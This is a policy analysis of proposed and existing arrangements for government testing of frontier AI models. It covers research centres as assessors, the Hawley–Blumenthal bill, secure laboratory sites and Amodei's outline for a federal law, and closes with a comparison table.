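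### Research centres as independent assessors

In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists proposes adding an independent check to the cyber testing under Executive Order 14409, where the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it. Under its plan, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centres, which are non-profit or university-run organisations that work mainly for a government sponsor, to assess the models. The federation names four groups with experience in AI and cybersecurity, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and part of MITRE.

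The centres would assess a model, but cleared federal officials would still make the final decision. The federation compares this with FedRAMP, the programme for approving cloud services for government use, in which an outside assessor examines a service before an agency authorises it. But in FedRAMP the cloud company usually pays the assessor. The research centres' agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work, so the centres would not depend on AI firms for money.

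The centres would still depend on the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the centres and provide most of their funding. A centre that told the NSA's director he had misjudged a model would be criticising an important part of its sponsor. The centres would probably catch technical mistakes, but they might be slower to object if the department wanted a particular answer. Publishing how often the director overruled the assessors, even without naming the models, would help outsiders notice such pressure.

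Another objection is that an extra review would use up some of the 30 days the order allows. The federation accepts that its plan would take time and money but thinks this is manageable, because the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. This argument is stronger for buildings than for staff, since the centres' cleared AI specialists presumably have other work. Moving them to model testing would leave fewer for the military projects they do now.

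Under the plan, NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners, the organisations that receive a model early. A laboratory could then at least find out whether it qualifies. The plan would not give anyone the power to stop a release, because the order does not.

Nearly all the Energy Department's laboratories are federally funded research centres too, although the federation names none of them. They would be an obvious choice if the government extended the tests to nuclear or biological hazards, but their staff would then assess products that their colleagues use.

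### Mandatory testing by the Energy Department

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (US Congress, 2025), proposed by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would make the Energy Department the main tester. The department would have 90 days to set up a classified testing programme. Developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to take part, and hand over the code, training data and model weights if the Energy Secretary needed them for the programme. A developer that did not comply could not release the system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

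The bill is weaker than these penalties suggest, because a developer has to take part in the programme but does not have to pass. The department would give the firm a report on the risks, and the firm could release the model even if the report found it dangerous. The Secretary might delay a release by asking for more information, since a firm that had not supplied it would be breaking the rules, but the information has to be necessary for the programme. The release ban also covers only access outside the firm, so a firm could still use a dangerous model internally.

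The programme's main purpose is to gather evidence for a later law. Within 360 days, the Secretary would have to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress, and then update the recommendation every year. The programme would also have to develop options for dealing with AI that exceeds human abilities, including "potential nationalization". It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

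The threshold would be hard to keep up to date. As training methods improve, developers can build more capable models with less computing, and some of these models could fall below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a resolution approving it. This would protect firms from a sudden expansion of the rules but leave the department with an outdated threshold for months or years.

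The definition of a developer includes anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system for use in commerce. If a laboratory's operating contractor fine-tuned a firm's model and shared it with companies, the contractor might count as a developer, in which case the department would be testing its own laboratory's product.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill provides no new money, and argues that the duty to hand over information, backed by a penalty, already amounts to regulation in practice. Supporters could reply that Congress cannot write sensible rules without better evidence, and that the department already employs many of the necessary experts. But a classified programme that had to start within 90 days would probably take those experts from existing tests or weapons work. An earlier bill, now defunct, had a more realistic budget. AGORA's *Department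 of Energy AI Act* (2024) describes its proposal to spend $2.4 billion a year for five years on AI at the department, including risk evaluation.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has not become law either. Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938* (2025), lists the bill's latest action as referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025, the day the senators introduced it. If it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and they would have to reintroduce it.

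### When the Energy Department is both partner and judge

The bill would make the Energy Department responsible for judging firms whose help it wants. A firm might supply a model for an important Genesis Mission project while the department's testers found that the same model gave dangerous advice about pathogens. A harsh report could embarrass the programme and upset a company that had donated credits to it. Even officials acting honestly might ask for another round of tests or describe a serious result as preliminary.

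The conflict could also harm the firms. The department would hold their code and weights while negotiating with them over prices, data and ownership. A firm might accept worse partnership terms because it feared a hostile report, or because it suspected that laboratory scientists would learn from its secrets and build a rival model.

The best argument for accepting the conflict of interest is that the Department of Energy already has the expertise. A new agency would need to borrow weapons experts from the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) or spend years training its own, and borrowed staff would still have careers at the department. Congress accepted a similar conflict when it left the department in charge of safety at its own nuclear weapons facilities.

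As partial remedies, the bill would require the programme to arrange independent third-party assessments and "blind" evaluations, in which the assessors presumably would not know whose model they were testing. This could reduce favouritism towards a partner. However, the department would have to do this only "to the extent feasible", and the bill does not require it to publish the results.

The conflict of interest would do limited damage to decisions about particular models, because the bill would not let the department block a model for failing a test. It might do more damage to the department's recommendations to Congress, because the department would advise on whether AI needs a new regulator while having an interest in keeping the job itself.

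A better division would leave testing to the laboratories and have an official outside the Energy Department, in CAISI or a new agency, decide what to do about the results. NNSA's experts could write and score a nuclear test, then report the result to that official. The official would need clearance to see the questions, because a one-line summary would be easy to soften and hard to challenge. The testers would still be under pressure, but the people who wanted the partnership would no longer decide how to respond to a bad result.

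### Secure sites at the laboratories

The government could also change where firms do their most sensitive work. If a firm trained or stored its most capable models at a laboratory, it could use the guards, isolated networks and staff checks that already protect weapons research. The main reason would be to prevent theft. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, said in October that AI companies lack the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models, Butcher reported.

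For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields. The experts ranked security partnerships between government and firms sixth in importance, and methods for auditing firms' security seventh. The partnerships would pay for protection that no company could justify commercially. Gekker and colleagues also want the government to share classified threat intelligence with firms and help vet staff who handle sensitive models. Their top ten priorities do not specify a site, but the national laboratories already have much of what such a partnership would need.

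Moving to a laboratory would also give the operating contractor control of the building, the power and the network, and the firm would have to follow the site's safety rules. The contractor could stop a training run in an emergency, even if no law gave the department power to judge the model. A firm would therefore want a contract that set out when the contractor could do this and who would pay for the lost time.

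Vetting would be a serious obstacle. AI firms employ foreign nationals, who generally cannot get a full American security clearance, and a firm might refuse to move a project if some of its best researchers could not enter the building. Gekker and colleagues suggest vetting adapted to AI work, which could be less restrictive than a clearance as long as the project stayed away from weapons secrets. But lighter checks would offer less protection against spies on the staff.

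Large firms would benefit most, because few others train models valuable enough to need such a site. Taxpayers might pay to protect the trade secrets of some of the world's richest companies. The government could charge rent, or contribute only to measures that protect the public, since a stolen model could help attackers anywhere. Three of the people who wrote the proposal work for Irregular, which sells security tests to AI firms and governments and could gain customers from the recommendations. They disclosed this, and RAND, a research organisation where several of their co-authors work, asked independent reviewers to look for signs of bias.

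Better security would not make a model safe to release, because a firm could develop a model securely at Los Alamos and then sell it to the public with poor safeguards. A secure site would work best together with a testing requirement, which the government could put in the lease.

### Amodei's outline for a federal law

Anthropic's chief executive published the most far-reaching of these proposals on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements, including firms' own risk assessments and outside evaluators working inside the firms. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would have to test frontier models for biological, cyber and other national security risks, and for the risk of losing control of a model. The government could then block a model's release, or even its training or internal use within the firm, if the risk to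 the public was unacceptable.

The fourth element is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a firm could use a much more capable model to help develop its next ones. A "qualified agency" could extend this period. The fifth is slowing the whole industry, which Amodei prefers to do by blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

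Anthropic has begun to do some of this voluntarily. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has let in outside evaluators, delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and adopted an experimental 14-day wait. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) notes that OpenAI's leaders called the same day for limits on how capable AI becomes, but did not propose that the government help enforce them.

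The science of testing may not be good enough to support a power to block models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects disputed judgements to be unavoidable because nobody can yet measure these risks well. Amodei proposes a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Such a process could require officials to give reasons and hear the firm's reply before acting, though it would not improve the measurements. The Commerce Department did neither publicly when it forced Fable 5 offline in June. Lifland supports the power anyway, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own.

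Lifland, who studies AI timelines at the AI Futures Project, also thinks the waiting period is too short. His group's model suggests that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because its other research continues. These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that what a firm must stop doing matters more than how long a single project pauses.

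Other critics doubt that an AI firm should design its own regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responded to an earlier version of Amodei's plan that relied more on outside monitors. Amodei had compared these monitors to bank supervisors, but Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. The November outline largely addresses this objection, since it would let the government block a model. Karpf also argued that Amodei's moral concerns conflict with his financial interests.

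The concern about self-interest remains partly unanswered, because large firms can afford resident evaluators and long tests more easily than new competitors can, so the law could protect Anthropic's position. However, the outline leaves out two things that a company seeking protection would normally want. Passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) show that Amodei would let states pass stricter laws and would keep firms liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they had followed the rules. If firms chose and paid the licensed private testers, they could pick lenient ones, as they can with auditors under the White House Accord. An agency could prevent this by assigning the testers and collecting a fee from the firms.

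A law based on the outline would also need a rule for government customers. The government might block the public release of a model because it was too good at weapons design, and NNSA might want the model for that same reason. Congress could exempt classified laboratory systems, but the department would then decide for itself whether the model was safe enough to use.

Congress has not yet turned the outline into a bill. Democrats take control of both chambers in January and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University said he expected the Trump administration to veto anything the Democrats passed (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

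### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who sets the standard | Who tests | Who can stop a project | Who pays | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's and NNSA's work with firms | The testers and the firm, case by case | CAISI, NNSA and laboratory experts | The firm; the Commerce Department has also used export law | Mostly the government; firms supply the models | In use; mostly voluntary |
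| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA's director, after consulting others | Government agencies | The firm | Mostly the government | In use; framework unpublished |
| British memoranda | AISI and the firm | AISI | The firm | The British government; firms supply the models | In use; not legally binding |
| Research centres as assessors | The NSA's director, as now | Federally funded research centres | The firm | Probably the Defense Department | Proposal |
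| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The Energy Department | The Energy Department, with outside assessors where feasible | The firm; the law bars release only if the firm does not take part | The Energy Department, with no new money | Not enacted |
| Secure laboratory sites | The Energy Department, for security; the contract, for anything else | Depends on the contract | The firm; the operating contractor, in an emergency | Probably both sides | Idea |
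| Amodei's outline | Congress and a government agency | Agencies or organisations that they license | The government or the firm | Depends on who tests | Outline; no bill yet |
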